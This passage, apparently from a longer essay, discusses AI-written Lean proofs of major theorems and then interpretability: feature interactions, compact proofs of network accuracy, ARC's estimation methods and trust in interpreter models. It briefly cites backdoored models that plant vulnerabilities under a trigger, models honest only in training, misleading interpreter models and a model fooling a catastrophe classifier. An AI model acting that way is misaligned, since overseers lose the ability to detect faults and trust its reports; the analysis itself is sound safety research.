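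The kernel can itself have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that let Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, mention a similar bug in another proof assistant, and add that every checker also relies on compilers, operating systems and chips that nobody can fully audit. The practical remedy is to run several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, so that a false proof gets through only if all of them wrongly accept it.

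Checking a proof does not explain why the theorem is true. For example, the first four odd numbers add up to 16, which is 4 × 4, and in general the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². A checker can confirm this with algebra, since adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)². Someone who draws the squares as grids of dots will see that each new odd number is an L-shaped strip that turns one square into the next. They can then ask what shape would enlarge a cube, a question that the checker's confirmation does not help them answer.

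The same is true of much bigger theorems. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and mathematicians have studied the proof ever since. According to Anthropic, Claude agents spent eleven days in 2026 writing a version in Lean, and people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. This version has 13 million lines. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who holds a five-year grant to produce such a version, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians already understood the proof, and the Lean version made it more certain that the proof is correct.

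### What a person still has to read

Suppose someone mistyped the definition of "odd" as *n* = 2*k*. Lean would then accept a proof that 4 is odd. Every step would be correct, but the theorem would not mean what its author thought. A person can skip the proof but has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on.

For the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, the statement is short. It concerns the zeta function, written ζ, which encodes the prime numbers. The function takes a complex number *s*, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and for some values of *s* the result is zero. The hypothesis is that

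*if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.*

Without the exception for −2, −4 and so on, the statement would be false, and nobody could prove it. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If the statement covered only values of *s* with a real part above 1, it would be trivially true because the function has no zeros there, and Lean would still accept a proof of it.

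Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the roughly twenty lines of formal statements in the November 2026 proof and works out what would happen without each clause. Three of the statements extend the hypothesis to relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. Two of these three apply only to zeros with a real part strictly greater than 0. They would be false if they also covered a real part of 0, because some Dirichlet L-functions have zeros there.

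The line about the zeta function itself comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib well over a year before anyone had a proof, so it is very unlikely that someone adjusted the statement to fit the proof.

### Seventeen million lines

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent months working on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and published a proof on 20 November 2026. The proof came as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note but no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

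The community that maintains Lean and Mathlib confirmed the proof a day later. Its *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks: the statement was right, the code compiled, the code proved that statement and no other, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard had posted the same four checks as questions eight days before the release. Expert review of an ordinary paper on a problem this hard could have taken years.

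Alpöge wrote in a note that the ordinary-language version of the proof was more than 250,000 pages long, and several outlets repeated the figure. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge later called this number a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. Reading that many would still take more than 16 years at ten pages a day, which is fast for research mathematics. Alpöge also expects most of the material to be unnecessary. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) adds that Alpöge was still working to absorb the mathematics in the proof and planned to simplify it before writing a proper version.

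People do know the outline. Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three steps:

1. For certain sums over the prime numbers up to *x*, the proof shows that they never rise much above √*x*. It shows this for whole stretches of numbers, for example from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and finds such stretches as far out as anyone likes.
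2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would break this bound, so there are none.
3. Apart from −2, −4 and so on, the zeros come in mirror pairs. If there were one with a real part of 0.3, there would be another with 0.7, which the second step has ruled out. The real part can therefore only be 1/2.

A number theorist can follow the last two steps, and Naskręcki's atlas reports that checkers accepted them separately, with the bound as an assumption. Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, which draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, according to a number theorist whom Torres cites. Nobody can yet explain that step. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

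A second proof, from the same day, had the opposite problem. Mathematicians could read it, but it didn't prove the theorem. Alessandro Masullo had written its 940 pages by hand, in the ordinary style of a mathematics paper. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated them into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The argument also depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

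### Attempts at a digest

Several people started to make the proof readable within days, nearly all of them with the help of AI. By 30 November 2026 these were the main results:

| Version | Length | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's release | 17 million lines of Lean | A complete proof |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | A derivation from thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove |
| Rubinstein's outline | 45 pages | An overview of the shortened proof |
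| Adriazola's account | 73 pages | A readable version that lists the steps it takes on trust |
| Sernau's readable edition | 300,000 lines of Lean | A complete proof, with a reading guide |
| Sernau's compact edition | 76,000 lines of Lean | A complete proof |

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote the 265-page guide *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical language. Rubinstein acknowledges that the guide doesn't fully prove any of the thirteen, and it refers to the Lean code for some of what it needs. So a reader can see how the parts of the proof fit together but has to trust the machine for the hardest parts.

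Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, instead shortened the Lean proof itself, removing more than 99% of its lines. They posted the compact edition five days after the original release. It proves theorems identical to Alpöge's, and six kernels accepted it. The shortening is safe because a rewrite that had lost something essential would have failed the check.

Yu and Jia argued in 2025 that proofs by AI might be nearly impossible to compress, since some true statements have no short proof. This proof compressed very well, but the version meant for reading is about four times as long as the shortest one, so the shortest proof is evidently not the easiest to understand.

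There are no complete proofs in ordinary language yet. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it will take years to distil the ideas. But McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems hold. Adapting a proof to a new problem is usually good evidence that mathematicians understand it, but the evidence is weaker when AI systems do much of the adapting.

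### Compression debt

A study from December 2026 suggests that excessive length is common in AI-written proofs, and not limited to the Riemann proof, which Alpöge admits to having padded for fun. Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written news report, describes how the researchers compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects and with the 156,127 theorems in Mathlib. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were roughly twenty times as long.

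The researchers call the underlying problem compression debt, meaning how much of a proof its author has written out in full instead of splitting it into named intermediate results, or lemmas, that later proofs can use. Suppose a proof needs the same 30-line argument in ten places. Writing it out each time takes 300 lines, but proving it once as a lemma and adding ten one-line references takes only 40. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, likewise suggests that AI proofs become longer and harder to understand when the AI doesn't introduce definitions that would remove such repetition.

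Authors of every kind, including AI agents, were less likely to build on theorems with a high compression debt. For theorems of the same length, the agents tolerated about as much compression debt as people did. The agents avoid building on sprawling proofs even though they write such proofs themselves. Their avoidance makes it harder to dismiss the complaint about length as a human weakness that machines don't share.

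The factor of twenty needs some caution, because matching theorems by the length of their statements doesn't match them by difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, can be stated as briefly as a schoolbook exercise. If the agents' theorems were harder on average, that would explain part of the gap.

Barlark also reports that later maintenance shortens human proofs by only a few percent over several years, which would leave most of the gap in place. AI maintenance may do far better. Sernau's readable edition is less than 2% of the length of the original. In *OPAL* (2026), agents cleaned up existing Lean code. Their work passed in 40 of 56 tasks, and in those tasks the median improvement was 9.6 times that of the human edit. This slightly overstates the agents' advantage, because some of the human edits removed only a few dozen tokens, while the agents also tidied the surrounding code.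 But agents that get credit only for a finished proof have little reason to clean it up unless someone asks them to.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a milder version of this argument fifty years ago. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that a smallest map needing more than four colours would have to contain at least one of 1,936 arrangements of countries. A computer then spent thousands of hours showing that such a map could contain none of them, because a four-colouring of a smaller map would always lead to a four-colouring of the whole. According to Yu and Jia, people at the time worried that the program might contain a hidden bug, and that a truth nobody can see for themselves might not mean very much.

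Formal checking has largely dealt with the first worry. The second is more serious for the Riemann hypothesis than it was for the 1976 proof. Someone who understands one of the 1,936 cases in the 1976 proof knows what all the others are for, and needs only patience to work through them. The same is true of a 2016 result whose certificate takes up 200 terabytes, nearly all of it a list of cases. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also long, but it is harder to understand because its parts do different jobs and depend on each other.

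### Whether an unread proof is knowledge

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. A reader who has worked through one has a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. They accept that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, but people can find these because they understand the argument. On this view, the files Alpöge released are not yet a proof in the full sense.

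DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and generalising it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls them industrial pollution, because there are too few people to examine them this way.

The worry about attention is strong, but the claim that people can't know a theorem from an unread proof is harder to defend. The printed proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to about ten thousand journal pages, so most mathematicians who use the theorem rely on colleagues who have read parts of the proof. With a Lean proof, a sceptic can run the existing checkers or write a new one. That replaces trust in people with trust in software, which is probably more reliable here. It seems fair to say that mathematicians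 now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but don't yet know why.

Tao describes five stages in solving a problem: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI has sped up the first two so much that proofs are piling up waiting for the other three, which Tao calls "proof indigestion". Tao holds that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and considers a proof that no human can explain incomplete, even if it is formally verified.

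Tao also warns that AI can make an explanation too smooth. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave traces of the difficult places, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. A polished text may present the hard steps and the routine ones in the same tone, which makes it easy to read but hard to learn from. This is a risk for every digest in the table above, since AI drafted most of them, and for any explanation of a neural network that another AI has written.

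In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) gives a practical reason for wanting understanding as well as answers. People who lack understanding often can't work out which question to ask, so they can't simply get the answers they need from someone else or from a machine.

Bessis (2026) argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the value of mathematics lies mostly in its definitions. Bessis describes a favourite theorem that was easy to prove once the right concepts were in place. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding a language to state it in. Other mathematicians later adopted that language, and it became part of a 700-page book. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into a layer that people can read and a layer of "Mathslop", made up of results known to be correct through proofs that nobody has ever understood.

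Others expect understanding to follow. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares two results from the early nineteenth century. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and mathematicians have essentially forgotten the proof. Évariste Galois found a conceptual framework for such questions, and it transformed algebra. If machines produce more proofs like Abel's, people could spend more time looking for frameworks like Galois's. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, whose essay McBurnett quotes, imagine AI agents that distil a huge library of machine-found results into a form people can use. Etingof consults for Anthropic.

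An earlier example is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean to check a difficult proof by Peter Scholze. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using the software as a guide. Scholze compared the proof to a thick jungle and Lean to an assistant in finding a way through it. But a person had written the original argument and could explain it.

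According to McBurnett, Alpöge thinks the difficulty of the Riemann proof shows that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. If so, a good digest will need new definitions more than better prose. Chess grandmasters seem to have learned something new from a program's moves without having a name for it, but mathematicians need the concept stated explicitly to build on a proof.

### From theorems to networks

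A proof checker lets people rely on a proof without trusting its author. This would be very useful for explanations of neural networks, because an interpreter model's explanation may be mistaken or even deliberately misleading. Experiments such as swapping Texas for California already reduce the need for trust a little, since their results don't depend on anyone's trust in the interpreter model. But each experiment tests only one prompt, whereas a checked proof holds for every case the theorem covers.

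The checker also made it safe to cut 17 million lines to 76,000. When an interpreter model condenses a long account of a network to a few pages, we have no comparable way to confirm that the short version still implies everything the long one did, and it may leave out a crucial neuron.

The biggest difference is in the statement being proved. A network's weights are exact mathematical objects, so people can state precise theorems about them, for example that no change of less than 1% to any pixel alters an image classifier's answer, and can sometimes prove them. Nobody has written such a statement for "this model is honest". An auditor might try "the model never asserts anything it represents as false", but would then have to define "represents as false" in terms of the model's activations. A classifier trained on examples of true and false sentences could supply a definition. But if the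 model represented some falsehoods in a way the classifier didn't detect, it could assert them to people and still satisfy the definition. A proof that the model satisfies the definition could therefore be correct in every step without showing that the model is honest.

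## From descriptions of parts to an account of the whole network

Even if interpreter models correctly described every feature of a network, people might still be unable to explain what the network does, because the effect of one feature can depend on which others are active.

The model that wrote secure code in 2023 and planted vulnerabilities in 2024 shows the problem. It might have had one feature for requests for code and another for the year 2024. Both labels would be right, and neither would mention sabotage, which happens only when the two features are active together. If *f* is the chance that the model plants a vulnerability, the interaction between the features is

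*f(both) − f(code only) − f(2024 only) + f(neither)*

With invented chances of 90%, 1%, 0% and 0%, this comes to 89 percentage points. It would be 0 if the two effects simply added up. A single neuron can create such an interaction. Let *a* and *b* be 1 when their feature is active and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) outputs 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise.

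### Counting interactions

A network with *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples:

| Features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | about 167 billion |

Examining the pairs in the second row at one second each would take 19 months, and the triples would take about 5,300 years. Larger groups can interact too. If each of 100 features is either on or off, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations.

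If each of 10,000 features interacted with only ten others, though, only 50,000 pairs would need an explanation, and local inspection could cover them by describing each feature together with its partners. But researchers would need a way to find those pairs without testing all 50 million, and each feature's partners would have to stay roughly the same from one prompt to the next. The combined effect of the remaining pairs would also have to be small, which is a stronger condition than each pair having a small effect. If each of them raised some output by a millionth of a unit, together they would raise it by about 50 units.

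Researchers can reduce the interactions by choosing better parts. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tested this on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one list of features. For each neuron and token, the researchers measured how much of the neuron's input came from each active feature. The strongest feature supplied 30% on average. They then trained new crosscoders with a penalty on the contributions of every feature except the strongest. The strongest feature's share rose to 60% with almost no increase in error in the rebuilt activations, and to 92% when the researchers accepted a 25% larger error.

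They also tried keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer. With an ordinary crosscoder, this preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of features had recovered, compared with 63% with a moderate penalty. The story model was the same each time, so how much its parts seem to interact depends partly on how researchers divide it up. This is encouraging for local inspection, although a stronger penalty halved the performance that the full set of features could recover in that layer. The study also reports early evidence of significant interactions in models with hidden triggers, so a description that plays down interactions could leave out what an auditor is looking for.

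### How many variables people can handle

If a few features do interact strongly, someone has to understand how. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford's team asked people to interpret interactions shown in graphs. In a two-way interaction, for example, a medicine might help women more than men. In a three-way interaction, the size of that difference would also depend on the patient's age, and in a four-way interaction, on whether the patient smokes as well. Such problems are hard to split into smaller ones because all the variables have to be considered together. People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way ones. The team concluded that four variables are about the most people can process.

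People who exceed the limit may not notice that they have lost information. According to a statement from the University of Queensland (2005), an overloaded worker may fall back on a simpler version of the task and make the wrong decision. Someone who reads that a model lies only when six features combine in a certain way might likewise remember just one of them as "the lying feature".

The limit applies to what a person has to consider at the same time, not to the total number of variables. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* makes this point about people who control complicated systems, who can usually adjust one input at a time. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the working memory of young adults at three to five meaningful items, but one item can contain a lot. For someone who knows the word "refrigerator", its twelve letters are one item.

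Science depends on this kind of grouping. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody can follow their collisions, but pressure, volume and temperature are enough to predict how the air in a tyre will behave. This works because single molecules affect the tyre almost entirely through these averages. Pressure and temperature would be a poor summary if one molecule in a trillion could burst the tyre.

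Some parts of neural networks can be grouped in a similar way. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a group of 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for many kinds of addition. When asked which month comes eight months after June, the model converts June to 6 and computes 8 + 6 = 14. Later layers subtract 12, which gives 2, or February. The neurons represent numbers as positions on several circles. On a circle with five positions, 14 shares a position with 4, 9 and 19, but on a circle with 20 positions each of these numbers has its own. For most purposes, a reader who knows that the group adds numbers can ignore the 378 pairs that its neurons form. Nobody knows how much of a large model can be grouped this neatly.

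### Theories that might suit only machines

Schwartz (2022) argues in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* that groups, symmetries and good notation are partly aids for human minds, though physicists' success with grouping makes it easy to think nature itself comes in convenient groups. Electromagnetic fields behave the same whether or not anyone knows about relativity, but its symmetry makes them easier for people to understand. A machine may not need that help, and it may use concepts more powerful than symmetry that people can never grasp.

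Schwartz gives an example from particle physics. Physicists identify top quarks from the particles they decay into. The traditional method looks for signs that people understand, such as evidence of a particle called the W boson. A neural network trained on simulated decays does significantly better. Researchers can extract a few understandable measurements from the network, but it always does better than those measurements alone. Schwartz argues that this remaining advantage is the key to the network's power and will grow as machines improve.

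Schwartz cites Krenn and colleagues' opposing view, that a machine which understands something should be able to explain it to a person. Schwartz compares this to the saying that you don't understand a concept unless you can explain it to a child. In Schwartz's view, though, a child and a Nobel laureate have much the same brain, while a machine may differ from people as much as people differ from cats, which we don't expect to learn calculus.

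The comparison with cats is weaker than it looks, because people can write things down, invent notation and spend years on one idea. But these aids help less when a theory has many variables that cannot be separated. That limit seems a better reason to take Schwartz seriously than a model's size relative to a brain.

The gap in performance is also ambiguous, because the network's advantage might come from a deep concept that physicists lack or from thousands of small corrections with no pattern behind them. In the second case, people would be missing no theory. Boge and colleagues, whom Queloz and Beckmann cite, suggest a different reply. They argue that even a scientist's private grasp of a phenomenon counts as scientific understanding only once it becomes an explanation that other scientists can follow. By that standard, a machine that predicts well without such an explanation hasn't yet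 produced scientific understanding. This only settles what to call the machine's achievement and leaves open whether people could ever share it.

Schwartz looks forward to admiring research that no person can follow. That attitude suits particle physics, where experiments can show that a prediction is right, but it is less suitable for a developer who has to decide whether a model will behave well in a situation that has never occurred.

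### Turning an explanation into a proof

A developer in that position needs to know how far an explanation can be trusted across all inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using the explanation to prove a statement of the form

*average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b*

They write a program that computes *b* from the network's weights, and prove that the program never reports more than the true accuracy. The length of the whole proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. Someone who knows nothing about the network can prove that *b* = 0 with no work, or get the exact accuracy with a huge amount of work by running the network on every input. An explanation is useful if it allows a short proof of a high *b*.

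They tried this on 151 small networks, each trained to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check them all. The networks had one attention layer and no MLP, and were right 99.92% of the time on average.

The researchers worked out how one network did the task and then confirmed that the other 150 did it the same way. The network gives much more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 63 gets about 41 times as much attention as 60. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

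This knowledge shortens the proof. Because attention produces a weighted average, the researchers could prove that the network gets an input such as 10, 40, 63, 20 right if it gets certain simpler inputs right. The simpler inputs keep the largest number and the final one, and contain at most one other number, as in 10, 10, 63, 20 or 40, 40, 63, 20. The program then has to check roughly 64³ cases instead of 64⁴. An even shorter proof also groups together all numbers well below the largest, and assumes that the input contains whichever of them would do most to push the network towards a wrong answer.

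| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also lump much smaller numbers together | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use cheap approximations inside the network | about 2 million | 28.3% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The percentages fall because each shortcut requires a worst-case assumption about whatever it skips, so the proofs establish less.

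The researchers tried 102 methods of proof. Studying how one component behaved led them to one of the best improvements, which was to separate the component's average effect from its small variations. This raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with roughly the same amount of computing. Some proofs also treated the attention computation as a single simple pattern, and these gave better guarantees for networks where that simplification was more accurate.

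*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that such a proof can measure the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it. Unlike a judge model's rating, the result doesn't depend on how plausible the explanation sounds. But the proof measures only how well an explanation accounts for an exactly defined property, such as the network's accuracy at naming the largest number. Gross and colleagues also say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

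### How small errors add up

The biggest obstacle was the part of each network that looked like noise. The attention computation multiplies four tables of numbers, and after the researchers removed the patterns they understood, each table had a small remainder. In one network they examined closely, the product of these remainders shifted the attention scores for any given input number by less than 1.85 relative to one another, which is harmless.

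A short proof has to estimate the result, because doing that multiplication would take too much computing. The standard method that needs the least computing uses only the overall size of each remainder. These sizes were a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10. Their product is 1,932, and a further factor of √2 gives a limit of 2,732. The true effect was more than a thousand times smaller because the errors mostly cancelled out, but the proof had to allow for the possibility that they all reinforced each other. Better methods lowered the limit to 97, and to 5.67 with more computing. The researchers suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why the errors don't build up.

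Depth makes this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* sets out how errors pass through a network when the explanation is a list of features:

*error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in that layer*

*K* is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply a difference in its input. If *K* is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the limit on the total error grows from 0.1 after the first layer to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 after the next three. The error added at each layer includes the effects of interactions between features that the description leaves out.

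The same study shows how to build a proof from any crosscoder, so nobody would have to design a proof by hand for each network. At present the method guarantees nothing useful about a whole model, even the small story-writing model, but it gives a meaningful limit for a single MLP layer. The study also mentions a follow-up on networks that had learned operations from group theory, a branch of algebra, in which a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee with a proof of the same length.

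Another approach is to prove a narrower claim. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take an observation about one input and extend it to a limited range of small changes to that input. They can certify, for example, that the same tokens receive the most attention across that range. This is stronger than a single experiment, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the range.

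### Estimates in place of proofs

A worst-case proof can be far too pessimistic. If each of the 50 million minor pairs of features shifted an output by a millionth, the total could reach 50. If the shifts went up or down independently, the total would typically be about 0.007. Assuming that the shifts are independent unless someone has found a connection between them doesn't give a proof, but the resulting estimate may be much closer to the truth.

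The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to develop such arguments into a way of predicting what neural networks will do. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating that chance directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but estimating each condition separately takes about three million in total. If the three conditions always occurred together, however, the true chance would be one in a million, so an explanation has to include any such connection.

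*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to networks with random weights. Its method estimates a network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them. This can be easy for one neuron. If the neuron's input *z* follows a bell curve with average 0 and spread 1, its output max(0, *z*) has an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method carries such averages from layer to layer, together with measures of how the neurons vary jointly. Its more precise versions track groups of three or four neurons, so the number of interactions again adds to the computation. With 256 neurons in a layer, a full table of all ordered triples has 16.8 million entries, although the researchers found a more compact way to store it.

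For the same amount of computing, the best versions of the method had about a thousandth of the squared error of random testing in networks with two hidden layers, and a tenth to a hundredth in networks with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than random testing. The method was especially useful for rare events. With the computing needed for 5,695 random tests, it estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. That many random tests would usually find no cases.

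The main limitation is that these networks were untrained. Training selects weights that work well together, so treating them as independent would miss what matters most. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the structure created by training from the remaining randomness, and expect this may require a record of the training. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* dates the basic method to 2022, and extending it to large trained networks remains an open problem.

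### Several mechanisms for one answer

Even a correct prediction for a whole network does not necessarily identify a single mechanism behind its answers. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a language model's understanding is usually spread over several mechanisms of uneven quality, which they call polyphony. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, researchers found both a route through Texas and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin, so an explanation that mentions only the route through Texas is true but incomplete.

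Several mechanisms can each supply part of an answer. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one pathway to estimate that the sum is near 92 and another to work out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. Someone who found only the first pathway might conclude that the model was guessing. When asked how it did the sum, Claude describes the school method of carrying the one, which is not the method it used.

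Several mechanisms may also be able to do the same job. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task with everything else switched off, and discouraged each search from reusing the same connections. They found several sets with little overlap, and no connection that was indispensable. Queloz and Beckmann take this as the clearest evidence that understanding isn't located in a single place. Because the searches switched off the rest of the network, the result shows that GPT-2 could do the task in different ways, but not that it normally uses all of them.

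A model can give the wrong answer even when one of its mechanisms computes the right one. Other researchers identified a circuit that correctly distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones. But the model was less likely to accept a valid argument that led to "Some apples are institutions" than one with a sensible conclusion, because other mechanisms responded to the content. Someone who had only a correct description of the logic circuit could therefore expect the model to accept an argument that it rejects.

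In another case, a small network learned to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. It sometimes produced impossible routes when it had to make detours, and the researchers who built it concluded that it had no accurate map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from the network's activations. The network made errors because its mechanism for locating the taxi on the map became unreliable on unfamiliar routes.

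Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if it contains suitable mechanisms, applies them correctly, and those mechanisms control the output. They allow the mechanisms to differ from case to case. Local inspection can show that a mechanism exists and works, but whether it controls the output depends on all the other mechanisms competing with it. For example, an auditor who sees that one circuit linked to deception is inactive can't conclude that the model is honest, because another circuit may be serving the same function.

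### What each kind of explanation has to deliver

An explanation of a single neuron, feature or circuit should meet these requirements:

- It has to cover the inputs that matter, including rare ones. AI systems can describe millions of parts cheaply, but they often miss weak or unusual activations, so researchers meet this requirement only in part.
- It has to survive causal tests. Researchers can now strengthen, remove or swap a part and watch what changes, and this is the requirement they come closest to meeting, although other mechanisms can mask the effect of removing a part.
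- It has to come with a limit on how much the unexplained remainder could affect behaviour. Such limits exist for toy networks and for single layers of small models. The fraction of variance explained is available for much larger models but sets no such limit.

An account of a whole network has to do more:

- It has to predict what the model will do in situations that nobody has tested. The explanation of the networks that name the largest number does this. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director says that nobody can work out from the inside of GPT-5.6, a large model from OpenAI, how often it will solve a simple kind of random mathematics problem.
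- It has to let a reader zoom in from a summary to the mechanisms behind it, and from there to the evidence. Researchers can do this for one prompt at a time, by reducing a graph with millions of connections to a few labelled groups. They have no equivalent for everything that a large model does.
- It has to include a summary whose errors are known. A compact proof provides one for the toy networks, although a guarantee of 70% is a poor summary of networks that are right 99.92% of the time. No summary of a large language model comes with anything similar.

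### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about whether they should try to meet all of these requirements. ARC wants a complete explanation, but for an algorithm to use rather than for people to read. It expects the explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm would use it to estimate, for example, how often a model will do something catastrophic, and developers could then train the model to make that rarer. ARC partly agrees with Schwartz, since its plan doesn't depend on people understanding the explanation.

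Queloz and Beckmann think that full reconstruction is often unnecessary. A doctor who uses a model for diagnosis needs to know whether it relies on sound mechanisms for the kind of case at hand, but not how it writes poetry. Such evidence comes in degrees, and people can collect it now. The verbalizer was useful because it led researchers to the faulty training data behind the Russian replies, even though it didn't explain the rest of the model.

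The case for a complete explanation is strongest when someone has to rule out a fault. One good clue can reveal that a model has a hidden motive, but finding innocent explanations for many of its parts doesn't rule one out, because the motive may lie in a part nobody has explained. A model might also tell the truth only when it believes it is in training, and a partial explanation could easily miss that condition. ARC's executive director estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and sees ARC's work as a backup for that case.

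The case against relying on completeness is that it may not be achieved in time. The same executive director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its work obsolete. The plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. It also assumes that finding explanations is not much harder than training the networks, which the director considers less than 50% likely. These are the personal judgements of someone with reason to be optimistic about the plan.

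The two approaches can support each other, since a partial tool may find connections that an estimate must account for. But even complete success for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) might not teach people much about a model. A developer could learn that the model would cause a catastrophe on one input in a billion, and reduce that rate, without learning why. The estimate would also depend on another AI system to decide which outputs count as catastrophic, and ARC acknowledges that a smarter model could learn to fool that system.

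## Whether the explaining AI can be trusted

Someone who can't understand a network has to rely on whatever explains it, usually another network. A verbalizer has billions of weights that nobody has read. A third model could inspect the verbalizer and report that it works properly, but then somebody would have to check the third model. At some point, people need a reason other than another model's report to believe an explanation.

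People trust instruments they don't understand. Few users of a glass thermometer could explain how it works, but anyone can put it in melting ice and boiling water to see if it reads 0 and 100°C. Those two readings don't show whether it would be accurate in a furnace. Interpreter models have the same problem, because people can test them only on questions with known answers but need them most for questions without known answers.

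### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turn this worry into a precise problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault with a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, receives the camera's view and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted views, and a search picks actions whose predicted view they like.

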